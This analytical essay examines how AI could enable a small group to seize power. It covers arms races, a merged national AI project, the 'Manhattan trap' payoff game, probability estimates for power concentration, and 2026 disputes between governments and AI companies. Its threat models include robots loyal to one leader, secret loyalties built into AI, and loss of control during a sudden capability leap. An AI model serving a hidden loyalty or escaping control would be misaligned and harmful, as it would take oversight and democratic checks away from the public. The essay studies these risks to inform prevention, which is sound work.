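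They also argue that the same technologies help citizens organise and expose corrupt rulers. In Hungary, revelations about corruption and new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters with smartphones and social media forced their leaders from office. Phones and social media seem to have contributed more to these successes than AI did. The rulers in these countries also still needed human workers, police and soldiers, so we can't infer from these cases whether protest would work against a government that didn't need people in those roles.

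## Does racing another country make a seizure of power more likely?

Rivalry between countries could help someone seize power in two ways. It could push armed forces to adopt AI before anyone has settled whose orders the machines obey. It could also give a government a reason to merge its AI companies into one secretive project, leaving very few people in charge of the most capable systems. Either could happen without the other, since an army might rush to buy robots from five competing firms, and a merged project might never supply an army. A ban on mergers would therefore not keep badly designed robots out of the army, and strict rules for buying weapons would not stop a project's directors from keeping the best AI for themselves.

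### Rushed armies

In Forethought's military scenario, robots follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for when the two conflict. Rivalry with another power explains why nobody has written one. Tensions are rising, the head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief, and the armed forces are under immense pressure to deploy quickly. An official who wants six more months to write the rule has to explain what the country will do if war starts in three months.

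In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. If so, emergency powers that a legislature grants during a race could give an executive much more power than the same grants did in the past.

Rivalry also gives armies some reason to be careful. Generals who expect to fight a capable enemy want weapons it cannot hack and a clear chain of command. Armed forces change slowly too, as Steckler's examples showed. The added risk depends on whether rivalry speeds up buying more than testing, and nobody has measured that.

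### One project, step by step

The two dangers could combine. This example uses an invented country, but most of the steps come from separate scenarios and warnings in Forethought's work.

If a democracy learns that a rival may be a year away from superintelligence, its president might merge the three leading AI companies into a classified national project. The country would then lose the people best placed to catch tampering, the experts at competing firms, who had both the skill and the commercial motive to expose misconduct. The public could also lose access to the best models. The companies had to sell theirs to keep up with one another, but the project would have no domestic competitors and could reserve its best model for a few officials.

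The project's director then replaces senior engineers with AI that carries out any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers overrule them because limits would slow the work. Once the engineers have gone, no employee is left to refuse an order to build in a secret loyalty. The army buys its robots from the project, now the only supplier, so it has no independently built system to use against them if they turn out to serve one person. As the robots replace soldiers, the president has less reason to fear that troops will disobey.

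Opponents challenge the automation in court, where the president's lawyers argue that delay would let the rival win. The judges allow it to proceed, as they do under pressure from the head of state in one of Forethought's scenarios. When the president later postpones an election, the legislature can still vote against the postponement, but the president commands the robots.

Every step before the last could be lawful, and the rivalry is a respectable reason for each. But the example shows only that each step could lead to the next. It assumes that AI can replace soldiers and senior engineers, and that the legislature, the courts and the public give way one after another. Foreign danger does not always make them give way. For example, the United States held a presidential election during the Second World War.

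### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in June 2024 that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance, and thought a start-up could not be trusted with it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a race to AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

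By December 2026 the United States had not merged its AI companies, which were still competing. The government had moved further from taking control in September, when, according to Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, President Trump and the heads of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Aschenbrenner's forecast has a year or two left to come true, and a serious accident could make that more likely. That same month OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator.

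The strongest argument for racing is that an autocracy might otherwise win. If superintelligence brings military dominance, a dictator who gets it first could take control of other countries, and the safeguards within democracies would not prevent it. The concern about permanent rule by a small group therefore applies to this outcome too.

A single project might also help a country race more safely. It would have one set of systems to defend and could draw on the government's best security, which would make its models harder to steal. Western companies would no longer cut corners to beat one another. If pooling their computing power sped up early progress and produced a longer lead over China, the project could later slow down to work on safety as AI becomes dangerous.

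### Why Forethought leans against a merger

Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western project disputes much of this, starting with the claim that a merger would lengthen the lead over China. China might respond by pooling its own resources, and might do so more efficiently than the US. It might also try to slow the US down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and it might innovate less because fewer teams would be trying different ideas. Even if the lead did grow, a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China could find it politically harder to pause.

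The effect on model theft is just as uncertain. One large project is a more tempting target, so it might face more serious attacks, and face them before its defences were ready. If it grew very big, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

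Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have the combined resources of its former competitors and would no longer need to win customers by proving that its AI served them rather than its developer. Without competition, it would also have less reason to sell advanced AI widely, which would leave everyone else weaker. It would probably grow closer to the government too, because the president could give it the attention now split among a dozen companies.

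In the note, Forethought tentatively concluded against merging, partly because it thought ordinary regulation could contain the race between Western companies. It also thought this race had some good effects, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Another reason was its fairly low estimate of the danger from AI itself. It put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and acknowledged that a higher figure could change its conclusion.

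Events since 2024 have weakened the judgement about regulation. A voluntary promise with no penalties falls far short of the well-regulated competition that Forethought compared with a merger. But this does little to strengthen the case for a central project, because the same government would have to design and restrain it. Forethought similarly argues that a government that regulates several companies badly would probably run one project badly.

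Forethought doubts that a merger is inevitable. Some people who accept the dangers still expect one, because they think training the best AI will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and the government can get what it needs for national security through defence contracts.

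Having several companies does not guarantee a balance of power, though. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability, and the police and the army might have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. Keeping the companies level would prevent this, but a closer race would leave them less time to work on safety.

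### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the assumptions used to justify it are true. A country has reason to race only if the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and governments understand this.

Racing to build superintelligence could start a war. A superintelligence that could disable nuclear deterrents would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, so China or Russia might attack American data centres before the project finished. A rival that could steal the models might prefer to keep up that way, but then the United States would have no lead. Better security against theft would therefore make an attack more likely. Rivals that did not understand what was at stake might not attack, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Washington might hide the project,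 though the energy use and construction would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win, but that would mean the race was so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

A country that avoided war might still lose control of the AI. If progress is gradual, other countries have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI ability. Methods for controlling AI are also most likely to fail during such a leap, since researchers would have developed them for much weaker systems and would have very little time to find new ones.

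A country that kept control of its superintelligence could still lose its democracy. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army would have the same advantage over their own country's army, courts and voters. A race also makes it harder to prepare for this, because the AI has to be developed quickly and in secret.

Supporters of racing could accept all this and reply that a country has no choice, since its rival will race whatever it does. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, where each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The trust-dilemma figures below are theirs, and the prisoner's dilemma uses the same figures except for the reward for racing alone, which is invented.

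| Payoff to the United States | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2 | 12 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |
| Both countries race | 1 | 1 |

In both games, if China races, the United States does better to race too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. If China holds back in the trust dilemma, the United States gets 10 for holding back and only 2 for racing, because even a winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its democracy. If China holds back in the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets 12 for racing, so it races.

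The figures also show how much each side needs to trust the other. If the probability that China holds back is *p*, the United States has an expected score of 10*p* if it holds back and 1 + *p* if it races. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. This threshold is low because the figures treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a race. If being left behind scored −10 instead of 0, the threshold would be about 58 per cent.

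Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, so the argument for cooperation depends heavily on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

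They are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, which now seems doubtful. Companies such as Anthropic sell their AI to the public and also use it to develop the next version, so an inspector could not easily tell a forbidden project from a large business. Their argument also does little to answer people who want to stay ahead for ordinary economic and military reasons and do not expect a decisive advantage.

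### A race that leaders win and citizens lose

The payoff table treats the United States as one person, but a president who would personally control the superintelligence might welcome the concentration of power. Citizens might score a lone American victory at 2 because it could cost them their democracy, while the president might score it at 12. The race would then be a trust dilemma for the citizens and a prisoner's dilemma for the president. The same could be true in China, where the leader might gain from a victory that made the rest of the Communist Party unnecessary.

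This objection weakens Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that cooperation is in each state's interest, because leaders decide whether to cooperate. Leaders still have reasons for caution, since a nuclear war or an uncontrollable AI would be a disaster for them too. But they might accept more of that risk than their citizens would, for a reward their citizens would not share. Legislators, generals and party officials who would lose from a seizure of power have a reason to insist on restraint while they can still influence the decision.

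### How likely are these outcomes?

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), estimates the probability of each route to rule by a very small group. It puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The total for routes that involve only the leader of an AI company is lower, at about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could see the danger and has the means to stop it.

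The two largest routes to a seizure of power are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which supporters of racing fear, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company, which opponents of a central project fear. Both sides can therefore cite the same estimates. A faster American programme might make a Chinese seizure of power less likely and an American one more likely, and the summary figures do not show which change would be larger.

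The company figure is low because a government can restrain a company while the two are separate. This counts against a merger, since a central project would give the same people control of both the most capable AI and the power to restrain it.

These numbers are based on gut estimates, not a record of past cases. Nonplus combined overall estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed guesses, and gave wide ranges. The estimates also assume that alignment has succeeded, so they leave out one of the main objections to racing, that it makes alignment failure more likely. They help compare one person's worries about different routes, but cannot settle whether a country should race.

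### Governments and companies in 2026

In early 2026 the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power.

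The disagreement over contract terms supports part of the case against a merger. Forethought had listed a supplier's terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, and here a supplier held out against the armed forces. A government project would have no separate company to refuse. But competition also limits what a refusal can achieve, because the government can punish one company and buy from another. Nobody attempted a coup, and the disagreement is weak evidence about how likely one is.

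Congress has so far considered regulating AI companies, not merging them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government directly slow a race by limiting how fast AI's capabilities grow.

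Evaluators with that much access would make it harder for a company's chief executive to use AI in secret. But the Commerce Department answers to the president, who might threaten to have a company's models blocked if it refused to cooperate. Safeguards against a coup by a chief executive could therefore help a president carry one out, unless Congress and the courts can check how the department uses its powers.

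### Could a central project resist a coup?

Forethought advises governments to avoid a centralized AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups from the start. Under its proposals, armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to seize power. The legislature would employ its own technical experts so it would not have to rely on the executive's account of what the systems can do.

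The project's role could also be narrower. In Forethought's most restrictive version, it would only carry out the first and most expensive stage of training and test the models for safety. It would then share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media. Partner countries that helped to pay for the project might demand their own inspectors, whom a president could not simply dismiss.

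Sharing access to models would also be useful without a merger. Cotra proposes that companies offer outsiders any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with a third party checking compliance. Outside access would give other companies and the public the means to defend themselves against the leading company. It could also give criminals and foreign governments dangerous capabilities, so officials in a race with China would have a ready reason to make exceptions.

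Forethought doubts that such rules would hold in a central project. A company that competes for customers has to sell good AI to survive, whereas a monopoly shares its models only as long as government policy requires. Forethought had seen no plan that explained what would stop a project from ignoring its restrictions once it became hugely powerful. Courts and legislatures could order it to comply, but its AI might have replaced the officials or soldiers they would need to enforce the order. Partner countries could withdraw their money and chips, which would hurt a project that was still growing but might come too late to stop one that already had superintelligence.
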